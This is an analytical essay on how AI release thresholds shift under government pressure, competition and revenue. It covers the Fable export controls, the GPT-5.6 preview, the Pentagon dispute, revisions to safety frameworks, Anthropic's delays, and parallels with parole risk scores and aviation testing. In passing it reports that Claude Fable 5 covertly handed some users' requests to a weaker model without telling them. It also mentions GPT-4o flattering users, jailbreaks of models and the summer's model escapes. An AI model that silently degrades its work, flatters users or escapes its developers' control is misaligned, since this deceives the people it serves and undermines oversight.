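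GPT-5.6 became publicly available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. When Axios reported that the administration had lifted its restrictions, a White House official replied that there had been none to lift. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

That is correct under the executive order, but OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion. On the day the preview began, Fable was still offline because of a letter that had arrived with almost no warning. When asked at the July hearing how the government could get the next developer to cooperate voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread.

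Officials wanted to change who could use GPT-5.6 and when. None of the accounts describes a demand for stronger safeguards or a particular test result. For 13 days, OpenAI departed from its usual practice of choosing its own first customers, then returned to it, at least for this model.

### Were the two companies treated alike?

Some of the difference between the two cases is easy to justify. Fable was already in use and researchers had reported a way around its safeguards, whereas GPT-5.6 was new and had no publicized failure. Delaying a launch also does less damage than withdrawing a product people have begun to rely on. Both companies' general users waited a similar time, 13 days for GPT-5.6 and 19 for Fable.

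OpenAI's trusted partners had GPT-5.6 from the first day of the preview, while Anthropic's lost Mythos 5 for two weeks, although they were using it to defend their own systems. If a short list of approved customers was safe enough for OpenAI on 26 June, it is hard to see why a similar list could not have kept Mythos 5 running on 12 June, with the one suspect company already removed.

In April, Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model, within six hours of testing, according to CNAS. Universal jailbreaks are more serious than narrow ones, yet the administration did not use export controls against GPT-5.5. One possible justification is that GPT-5.5 is less capable, so a jailbreak of it unlocks less. This argument from marginal risk is sound, but it also counts against the Fable decision. If GPT-5.5 was acceptable with a universal jailbreak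 because it could do only limited harm, a narrow jailbreak that got no more out of Fable than GPT-5.5 already offered should have been acceptable too. The administration's position is consistent only if officials had reason to think that Amazon's technique could do much more than Amazon had demonstrated.

OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 continued for eight days after Fable became available to everyone again on 1 July. If GPT-5.6 had similar abilities and equally good safeguards, its wider release after that date added less marginal risk than it would have in June. Officials may have thought GPT-5.6 was more dangerous, or they may still have been testing it. They published no criteria for choosing the partners or ending the preview, so outsiders could not check whether they would treat the next developer the same way. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that questioned Kessler,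 made a similar complaint about major policies that reach single companies in private letters.

The request to OpenAI was still an improvement on the letter to Anthropic, because it came before the launch and left some customers with access. The administration seems to have moved within two weeks from an abrupt ban to something close to the procedure in its own executive order. That would count as learning if officials applied the same procedure to every developer with a similar model.

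### The Pentagon's demand for fewer limits

Months before the Fable episode, the administration had pushed Anthropic in the opposite direction. The Pentagon wanted a new contract that let it use the company's models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic asked for exceptions so that its models would not control autonomous weapons or carry out mass surveillance of Americans. When neither side gave way, the administration told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had never before given to an American business. This kept Anthropic's models out of the armed forces and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon.

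This dispute was about which uses a developer may forbid after it has decided a model is safe enough to sell. The Pentagon's phrase would have moved that choice from the company to the law and the officials who interpret it.

A reasonable argument for the Pentagon's view is that elected governments, unlike software suppliers, answer to voters for how they fight and spy. Holding a model back can also do more harm in war than in ordinary business. In the usual example, if holding the model back from a military task does 3 units of harm instead of 1, the threshold rises from 10% to 25%, even though the model is no more reliable.

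But that reasoning has to be applied to each task separately. A failure also does more harm when a model controls a weapon, and if the harm from failure and the harm from not using the model both triple, the threshold stays at 10%. "Any lawful purpose" covers every task, including those where a mistake would be worst. No account of the dispute includes new evidence that models had become safer for the two uses Anthropic wanted to exclude. As a demand to accept more risk, "any lawful purpose" therefore went beyond the evidence. Its defenders would answer that the dispute was always about who should decide, which evidence about reliability can't settle.

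The punishment also covered uses of Claude that were not in dispute. An agency that used Claude to summarize documents had to stop, although neither exception would have affected its work. The government could have bought weapons software elsewhere and kept Claude for everything else.

Anthropic challenged the decision in court, with mixed results. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the government had made two parallel designations under different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other, the Pentagon's, by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The Next Web (2026) reports in *Anthropic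 asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that on 13 October the company asked for a rehearing. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

The majority's reasoning is about the supplier more than the contract. A military that depends on a model has reason to worry if its maker can alter the model during an operation. But dropping the two exceptions would not have removed that ability, and any developer that updates its own models has it to some degree. A consistent policy would apply the same concern to Anthropic's competitors. The government can answer that a company that has already objected to some military uses is more likely to interfere, but that makes the company's stated views part of the risk assessment, which is close to what the California court objected to.

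The California ruling concerned a different decision, so it doesn't prove that the June export controls were also retaliation, and Sacks denied any connection. The administration's two positions can also be consistent. Someone who thinks the government should decide how dangerous AI models are used will object both when a company sells one too freely and when it refuses the army.

Anthropic kept its two limits and lost the military as a customer, so the Pentagon got neither the contract it wanted nor Anthropic's models. The limits may prevent little harm, however, by Anthropic's own reasoning about marginal risk. In June the company said that withdrawing Fable achieved little because other models could do the same things. If another developer sells the Pentagon an equally capable model for any lawful purpose, Anthropic's refusal also achieves little.

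## How competition and revenue move AI companies' own standards

AI developers wrote most of their safety standards themselves, so they can rewrite them when a rival gets ahead. By February 2026, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had frameworks that let their safeguards depend on what other companies did. But that November, Anthropic delayed training its next model even though its competitors were only months behind.

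### Why each company waits for the others

A company that holds back a model loses sales at once, and some customers may never return. The harm it avoids might never have happened, and much of it would have fallen on other people. In an earlier example, losing 2 units of revenue raised a developer's threshold from 10% to 30%. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur "a race to the bottom".

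Suppose two companies each have a new model and can release it now or test it for three more months. If they release at the same time, each earns 10 units. If one releases first, it takes 3 units of sales from the other, so it earns 13 and its rival 7. Skipping the tests also has an expected cost in lawsuits and lost trust, which is 4 units for a company that skips them alone but only 2 each if both do, because neither then looks unusually reckless.

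| | B tests | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A 10, B 10 | A 7, B 9 |
| **A releases now** | A 9, B 7 | A 8, B 8 |

If A expects B to test, it does better by testing too (10 against 9). If it expects B to release, it does better by releasing (8 against 7). With these numbers, A will test only if it thinks B is more likely than not to test. Both companies may therefore rush, even though each would have tested if it had expected the other to.

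If A believed B's promise to test, that would solve this problem, but not if a head start were worth more. If releasing alone won 5 units of sales instead of 3, A would earn 11 by releasing and 10 by testing, so it would release even if it trusted B completely. B would do the same, and each would end up with 8 units. To get the 10 units each would earn if both tested, they would need an enforceable rule. The table also leaves out the harm to the public, which is greatest when both rush.

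Competition can raise standards too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then take more interest in the practice. Anthropic also points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own. That fits Amodei's account, though all three companies were facing the same public worries about AI. This kind of competition works better for practices that recruits and customers can see, such as a published policy, than for less visible ones, such as an extra month of testing.

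### The clauses about competitors

In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". The company said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed and publicly acknowledge any adjustment. It would also check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at "a level more protective".

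Fortune (2025) reported that critics, including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, objected to this clause. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the framework's standard for how sure the company must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment". The Decoder noted that the new version came soon after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews.

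The clause relies on the same marginal-risk argument that Anthropic later used to defend Fable. But OpenAI and its rival can both make this argument. If either model alone is enough for an attack, each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model wouldn't prevent the attack, even though withdrawing both would. OpenAI's condition about overall risk guards against this only if the company counts the harm that the two models together make possible.

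The clause also can't excuse OpenAI from legal requirements. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets some of them, and leaves the 2025 framework in use for the company's own approach to severe risks.

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework has a broader condition than OpenAI's. Whether Google adopts the safeguards may depend on other developers adopting similar ones, since one company's security does little for the public if thieves can steal an equally dangerous model elsewhere. This condition could apply before anyone has released something dangerous, unlike OpenAI's clause, which applies only after a rival has done so.

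Anthropic made the largest change. Its original policy, from September 2023, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted by PC Gamer) if its safety procedures could not keep up. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from a stricter set of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says of these recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

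| Date | Framework | What changed | Evidence about risk cited for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Up to six months between full assessments instead of three; early autonomous abilities no longer trigger stricter safeguards | A new judgement that those abilities did not need them |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Safeguards may depend on other developers | None; the reason concerns rivals |
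| April 2025 | OpenAI | Requirements may change after a rival's unsafe release | None; the reason concerns rivals |
| May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | Security standard excludes more kinds of insider | None in the company's summary |
| February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | No unilateral commitment to pause | Test results too ambiguous to settle the risk |

Some of the smaller changes had little to do with rivals. Anthropic lengthened the interval between assessments in 2024 after missing its three-month deadline by three days, and it said the short interval had favoured frequent tests over better ones. The May 2025 change is harder to defend, because Anthropic narrowed its security standard, making it easier to meet, in the same month that it first put that level of safeguards into use.

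### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic gave three main reasons for version 3.0: its tests had become ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards. To support the third reason, it cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

Ambiguous evidence about risk is a poor reason to loosen a standard. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were unclear, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. None of this suggests that the risk had fallen. If anything, the estimated risk should be higher for a model that passes the tests than for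 one that fails them.

The case for the change therefore depends on what one company could achieve by pausing alone. Anthropic argues that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". According to Semafor, an executive gave TIME a more immediate reason, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement reported by Firstpost.

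In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley uses numbers to illustrate the argument for continuing. If a company thinks there is an 80% chance that things go well if it builds powerful AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does, then stopping alone would, by its own estimate, make a good outcome less likely.

But racing looks like a worse bet if it makes everyone less careful. If it lowers those chances to 70% and 50%, and the company has an even chance of finishing first, the overall chance of a good outcome is 60%, no better than if the company had stopped. Each company may also believe that it is the careful one, and then they all race.

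Anthropic kept some of its commitments to delay. It promises to delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that a model is safe if the model could double the pace of AI progress and Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one like it. It also promises to delay if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are worse. These promises resemble the two-company example, in which each company will test if it trusts the other to test too.

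In practice the conditions will seldom hold. Amodei writes that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic would rarely have clear evidence of a safe lead. The other promise no longer applies if even one competitor is careless. The policy does make it harder to use rivals as an excuse, because the board and a separate oversight trust must approve any risk report that relies heavily on marginal risk. An April 2026 revision also made clear that the company can still pause whenever it thinks it should.

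In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its word, and that some now distrust every AI company's safety commitments. He objects that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself whether the argument is good. On his reading, the policy contains "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about releasing models (Mowshowitz).

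The February decision was still drawing criticism nine months later. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organization, published a statement that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company". *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the organizers cited the dropped commitments, and that the statement accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning against it. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Tegmark, and numbered more than 1,000 by 24 November, by the organizers' count. They ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, so they probably did not all want Anthropic to do the same thing.

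### Anthropic's delays in November 2026

Twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

Amodei described two other delays. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because the classifiers that catch misuse "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. It had also limited its own employees' use of a model while it continued testing. News reports sometimes conflated these decisions. For example, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six-week delay as a delay to the release.

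The delays are evidence that companies do not always give way to competition. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $17 billion in revenue that quarter, but its growth had slowed, it made an operating loss of $567 million and it had committed to about $895 billion in future spending. Its revenue averaged about $1.3 billion a week. If the next model raised sales by a fifth, delaying it by six weeks would cost about $1.6 billion in revenue.

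Anthropic also gave up part of its lead. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects that lead to be less than a month when the company most needs it. Faster research makes each lost week matter more. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the nonprofit METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Six weeks now brings about as much progress on those tasks as twelve weeks did then.

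The delay sets Anthropic back by less than six full weeks because smaller research projects continued. Amodei expects these to "make up some (but far from all)" of the delay, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would spend the time on later stages anyway. Records of how the company used its computers would answer that, and outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. Staff transfers are harder to fake, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already transferred dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

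Anthropic had held models back before. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that the company held Mythos back for four months. In August it also had an unreleased "Model 2" that it did not plan to sell, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). But its staff used that model heavily for coding and generating data. A company that keeps a model to itself loses revenue but can still use the model to get further ahead, so limiting internal use is a stronger sign of caution than delaying a product.

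### What prompted the delays?

Amodei says a finding about the classifiers prompted the release pause. If so, Anthropic should have results from before the decision showing how far the classifiers fell short, and it should resume releases once they meet the standard. If it resumed earlier because a rival had launched something better, that would suggest competition had changed the standard.

Amodei explains the pretraining delay differently. He writes that Anthropic chose to require better security and alignment for the next generation of models, and that no incident or suspected incident prompted this. The summer's escapes may still have changed the company's view of the risk. Some of the planned work, such as cleaning up training tasks and building highly restricted computing clusters, resembles the repairs Anthropic made after the escapes. But those repairs began within weeks, while the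 delay came about four months after Anthropic disclosed its first incidents.

Anthropic can't have announced the delay to help a coming share sale, because it had already raised $81 billion and begun trading on 19 November. It might have wanted to support the share price. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that the price had dipped below the original $83 during the previous week, and it rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The delay may not have caused that rise, since Nolan reports rumours that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption. Knowing when Anthropic chose the delay would help, because a decision made before its shares began trading wouldn't have been a reaction to their later fall.

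Politics is harder to rule out as a motive. Democrats had just won control of Congress, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) connects the announcement with growing demands for restrictions on AI. The new Congress meets in January, when the delay is due to end. In the essay announcing the delay, Amodei also proposed a law that would make companies wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one, and a voluntary delay makes that proposal more believable. A delay meant mainly for politicians would probably end on time regardless of progress on safety, but Amodei has said Anthropic will extend this one if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

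The delay also fits the two-company example. OpenAI had announced in September that it was pausing training of its most capable models, so Anthropic could slow down without expecting its main rival to overtake it. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", and Johnson takes him to mean that the company won't stand by while competitors pull ahead. The best test would be for OpenAI to release a much stronger model before Anthropic had finished its security work.

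Critics consider six weeks far too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China.

### When users object

Customers can also push a company to reverse a decision. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It had withdrawn a flattering update to GPT-4o that April. Many users protested the removal, some because they had become attached to the older model. Within about a day Sam Altman said that paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back.

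In that time, OpenAI had learned that people would miss GPT-4o more than expected, but nothing to suggest that the model was safer than it had thought. In OpenAI's own tests with prompts designed to invite flattery, GPT-4o gave flattering answers 14.5% of the time and GPT-5 less than 6%. Wrongly withholding a model does more harm when people miss it more, which can justify accepting more risk.

The protests over GPT-4o's removal may have come disproportionately from the people a flattering chatbot could harm most. Someone who depends on a model for comfort loses more when it disappears but may also be more easily misled by it. Offering GPT-4o only to subscribers did not separate the users who would miss it from those it could harm. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, when it said that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

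Anthropic conceded less to its users in June 2026. Documents published with Claude Fable 5 revealed that the model would pass some requests about advanced AI development to a weaker model without telling users. After researchers accused the company of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*), it agreed to show users when this happened, but it kept the limits and so accepted no more risk.

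The limits also happened to hinder Anthropic's competitors. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that the company with the best model should instead stop using it for its own AI research and let everyone else have it (Fortune, 2026). Howard's plan would slow the leader while helping others catch up, so it would slow overall AI progress only until they did.

### Slowing down together

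In August 2026 several companies slowed down at about the same time without a formal agreement. OpenAI held back its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compares the moment to a caution flag in motor racing, when every driver must slow down and nobody may overtake, although nothing stopped an AI company from overtaking the others.

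More than 1,100 people working at AI companies had already asked for something firmer in *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). It did not ask any one company to stop. The signers' employers compete with one another for staff, so they also have some commercial reason to consider the signers' views.

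Amodei called for slower development in September, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that AI companies should not police themselves and points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors at the time. A general slowdown could protect the leader's position, whereas delaying only its own next model, as Anthropic did two months later, weakens it.

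Agreements between competitors also raise a legal problem. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

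The subscribers have a point in principle, because customers lose when companies agree to delay better products. But in the two-company example, the agreement also prevents harm to people who aren't customers. Even an unsuccessful lawsuit could make executives less willing to discuss their plans, so each would know less about what the others intended.

In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a limit that companies could check. He published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text and falls as models improve, and suggested that each developer commit to keeping its loss above a common limit until it could understand and monitor its models better. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but thinks a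 limit based on loss would need other measures to make up for its weaknesses.

Pretraining perplexity doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining, including much of its skill at science and coding, so a company could stay within a limit on it and still make its models far more capable. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the limit but warn that developers could game it. They point out that a model that never used the letter "Z" could still be extremely capable. It would predict ordinary text a little worse, so its score would understate its ability. A company that suspected a rival of doing this would have less reason to restrain its own development.

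## Rules and institutions meant to hold a threshold steady

A common limit on pretraining loss would commit AI companies to a standard before they know which model it will hold back. For decades, parole systems have used guidelines and risk scores for the same purpose. These have done little to steady decisions when parole board members can ignore them, and when they are binding, they can keep people in prison who would have been safe to release.

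### Guidelines, scores and overrides

Georgia's parole guidelines recommend a prison term for each combination of offence severity and risk of reoffending. Two people with the same combination should serve about the same time. Yet the gap that opened between Muslim and non-Muslim prisoners after 9/11 remained when researchers adjusted for the recommended term. Parole board members were free to depart from the recommendations.

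The grid at least made the shift measurable, because it recorded what the board would normally have done. A state could also publish how often its board departs from the guidelines for each group of prisoners. In Georgia this would have revealed a shift slowly, because only about 18 Muslim cases came up each month, few enough that their monthly parole rate could swing by 20 percentage points in either direction by chance.

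Colorado's parole board already had risk scores when a parolee murdered Tom Clements. The scores may have protected members from blame for continuing to release people, as the recommendations to bail judges seem to have done in Kentucky, though waits had begun to fall well before the board had any scores. The scores also left the board a great deal of freedom. Gaes and Laskorunsky calculate that, for most offences, a prisoner with a ten-year sentence first becomes eligible for parole five years before the state must release them, not counting any credits for good conduct. Recent minor misconduct had no effect on release, although the board is supposed to consider it.

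Overriding a risk score can improve a decision by adding information the score left out, but it can also discard accurate information. Suppose a score correctly divides a hundred prisoners into fifty with a 5% risk and fifty with a 25% risk. A board with a 10% threshold that follows the score releases the first fifty, and 2.5 of them fail on average. If the board replaces ten of those fifty with ten higher-risk prisoners on a hunch with no predictive value, it still releases fifty people, but an average of 4.5 fail. Most of the bail judges described earlier made swaps of this kind.

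Overrides can also reveal a moving threshold. If a board refuses twice as many low-scoring prisoners in the month after a notorious crime, and their files contain nothing new, its members have probably become less willing to accept the same risk. To check this, the board has to record the score, the decision and the reason in every case, including those where it agreed with the score.

### Louisiana's parole score

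Louisiana removed the override. Its score, TIGER, began as a way to decide which prisoners needed addiction counselling, therapy or job training. The state's corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University (LSU) developed it with a $1.75 million federal grant. It replaced a 13-question tool that was right 62% of the time. That was only 4–9 percentage points better than predicting success for every parolee, since 42–47% were returning to prison within five years, by the university's figures. By 2021 every prisoner had a TIGER score, which guided parole decisions but did not determine them, according to LSU (2021).

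Louisiana Governor Jeff Landry signed a law in March 2024 under which only prisoners rated low risk by TIGER, the state's risk-scoring tool, can now apply for parole. About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, have moderate or high ratings, although some of them could not have applied anyway. Seven experts told ProPublica, which examined the law with Verite News, that no other state uses risk scores to automatically exclude large numbers of prisoners from parole consideration.

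Most of the facts behind the score are fixed, such as age at first arrest, work history and past parole violations, and nothing a prisoner does inside to reform can improve it. Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair, had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment. Two months before his hearing, officials wrote that his moderate score made him ineligible for parole. In 2021 the board had paroled Alonzo Allen, who had the same score and a similar record, after his prison warden praised his progress. Almost four years later, Allen was sober and driving a truck.

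Neither one success nor one murder proves much about a parole policy, but the two cases show what the board can no longer consider. Suppose a hundred people share a score that correctly implies a 40% risk, and a careful hearing could divide them into fifty with an 8% risk and fifty with a 72% risk. A board with a 10% threshold would release the first fifty. If it used only the score, it would keep all hundred in prison, including the 46 people in the lower-risk group who would have done no harm. Georgia's emergency release in 1981 suggested that boards sometimes have such information.

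The law's effects are hard to separate from those of the changes that came with it. Landry appointed five of the board's seven members. Prisoners now need three years without a disciplinary offence instead of one, and every panel has to be unanimous. A later ProPublica analysis found that the board paroled 858 people in the two years before Landry took office and 185 in the two years after. Hearings fell from 1,785 to 714. At the old grant rate of 48%, the board would have paroled about 343 people in those 714 hearings, so roughly three-quarters of the drop came from fewer hearings and the rest from a lower grant rate. The score accounts for only part of the fall in hearings. An official says that a 2017 law had temporarily made more prisoners eligible for parole, and that this additional group had since run out.

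The unanimity rule tightens decisions even if no member changes their mind. If three members would accept risks of up to 5%, 10% and 15%, a majority vote gives a panel threshold of 10%, and a unanimous vote gives 5%. The board assigns members to panels at random. Two of Landry's appointees vote for release about 21% of the time and the chair nearly twice as often, so a prisoner's chances depend heavily on which members are assigned. The state has fixed the score but made this source of inconsistency worse.

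Louisiana also abolished parole for nearly everyone whose crime took place after 1 August 2024. The state reports that 40.3% of people who served their full sentences returned to custody within five years, compared with 22.2% of parolees. Much of that gap presumably exists because the board chose safer people to parole. But Georgia's experiment with making people serve at least 90% of their sentences suggests that prisoners also do less to reform when it can't earn them earlier release.

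### A tolerance set in advance

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar choice in AI regulation, between specific rules and broad principles. Specific rules are easier to enforce and let companies know what to expect, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Broad principles such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" adapt better but leave more room for argument. Schuett and colleagues recommend that regulators start mainly with principles, supervise companies closely, and add rules as they learn more. For a release threshold, that means accepting some drift until regulators know enough to write the right rule.

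*Bounding the Black Box*, the paper that contrasted AI with aviation, proposes that a public authority set the highest acceptable failure rate and the conditions under which it applies, while leaving the method open. Testers then calculate an upper limit on the system's true failure rate, and the system passes only if that limit doesn't exceed the acceptable rate. Levy and Perl compare setting this rate to setting a speed limit, which implicitly accepts some accidents. They want the rate and its justification on the public record, where the people affected can contest them. A regulator who wanted to be stricter after a scandal would have to change the rate openly.

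The amount of testing depends on the tolerance. Suppose the authority accepts one failure in 1,000 attempts and wants 95% confidence that a model does better. A model that fails at exactly that rate gets through *n* independent trials without a failure with probability 0.999^*n*. Testers need enough trials to push this below 5%:

0.999^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

About 3,000 trials without a failure are therefore enough. A model that fails once can still pass, but it then needs about 4,740 trials in total. A computer can run that many prompts in an afternoon, but 3,000 trials that each need an expert in a laboratory would take years.

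Developers could still game the test by retaking it. A model exactly at the tolerance has a 5% chance of a clean run. If a company submits 20 trivially different versions of such a model, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The authority therefore has to count failed attempts as well as the final one.

Ruling out rare catastrophes takes an impossible number of trials. A tolerance of one in a million requires about three million trials without a failure, and the aviation standard of one in a billion requires three billion. Levy and Perl's method needs far more because it uses a cautious formula, Hoeffding's inequality, to turn test results into an upper limit on the failure rate. Even a tolerance of one in 1,000 then requires about 1.5 million trials. Their worked example, an emergency braking system with a tolerance of one in a billion and 99% confidence, requires over two billion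 billion images. They acknowledge that the formula is very conservative and present the example as a proof of concept.

Their method saves some effort by estimating how close a system comes to failing instead of waiting for failures. It makes many small changes to an image, records the system's score for a wrong answer after each change, fits a bell curve to those scores and calculates how often they would be high enough to count as a failure. With language models, the scores often don't follow a bell curve, and in those cases the guarantee doesn't hold. Levy and Perl report that in one such case the estimate was still within 0.17 percentage points of the truth, but that is 1.7 failures in 1,000, which is larger than the tolerance in the example above.

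The certificate also covers only ordinary variation in the inputs, not deliberate attacks, so a model could pass and still be vulnerable to a jailbreak. Three thousand random requests may easily miss a wording that works every time, and an attacker needs to find it only once. Even a model within its tolerance of one failure in 1,000 could fail a thousand times in a million dangerous requests.

Levy and Perl would have a certificate expire, and require a new test, after every material update to the system or change in how people use it. This is manageable for a braking system but demanding for a chatbot that its developer revises every few weeks. If the new version can do things the old one couldn't, the authority may also need to reconsider which failures to count.

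Aviation has had better results with numerical standards. Levy and Perl cite a 2011 paper for the claim that no commercial airliner had crashed because of a failure in software certified under the industry's main standard. But in 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software acted on faulty readings from a single sensor. The software did what its designers had specified, and testing against a tolerance can't reveal that the specification itself is dangerous.

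No major jurisdiction had adopted such numerical tolerances for AI when Levy and Perl wrote, so nobody knows whether regulators would keep to them after a disaster. The approach works best for frequent, measurable failures, such as a model complying with a known type of harmful request. Decisions about catastrophe will still depend largely on judgment, so it matters who makes them.

### Outside evaluators and investigators

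An outside evaluator working inside a company can see test results before pressure to meet the launch date builds, and can check whether the stated reason for loosening a safeguard is the real one. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that all leading AI companies admit such evaluators. Anthropic has since done so, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended similar steps across the industry. The arrangement is too new to have a track record.

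Access does little if the company can replace an evaluator it dislikes. Suppose three evaluators would approve models with risks of up to 5%, 10% and 15%. A company that can choose among them will get a threshold of 15%, set by the most lenient evaluator, whereas Louisiana's unanimity rule gives the strictest member control. If a regulator assigned the evaluator, the company could not make that choice. Evaluators also need the right to report outside the company, because otherwise executives under commercial pressure would decide what to do with bad news.

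Investigators arrive after a failure, when the pressure to overreact is greatest. In aviation they look for causes and leave blame to others. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the Uber crash, can't fine anyone, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. Pilots can also report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator normally waives penalties for unintentional violations they report promptly.

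This makes people more willing to explain what went wrong, and the explanation helps set the scope of the response. If investigators find that one filter failed, a regulator can restrict the models that use it until engineers replace it. AI has no equivalent body. OpenAI and Anthropic largely investigated their own escapes in the summer of 2026, and outsiders had to rely on what the companies chose to publish.

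An investigation without blame could let a reckless company off lightly. Aviation deals with this by keeping safety investigations separate from enforcement, so a regulator can still punish a company using evidence the regulator gathers itself. Protection for people who report mistakes should also exclude anyone who hides them, as Cruise did.

### Waiting periods

If the waiting period is fixed, a company can't shorten it in response to a rival's launch, and it doesn't have to announce a pause that investors might read as weakness. Requiring both companies to wait would also remove the reason to hurry in the earlier example, where each rushes because it expects the other to. In his November proposal, Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one.

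How much a company learns in that time depends on how often a flaw causes a noticeable failure. A flaw that causes one every 30 days on average has an 86% chance of appearing within 60 days and a 95% chance within 90. A flaw that causes one once a year on average has only a 22% chance of appearing within 90 days. The company also learns nothing if it leaves the model idle during the wait, so a law would have to specify what testing must take place. A company could also avoid the wait altogether by improving its models in steps too small to count as "much stronger".

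Parole already has fixed waits, which can keep people in prison longer than necessary. Louisiana prisoners denied parole must now wait five years to reapply, up from two in at least some cases, so someone who becomes safe to release after one year stays in prison for four more. A fixed wait delays an AI company that finishes its tests early by only weeks.

### Who can block a model, and on what proof

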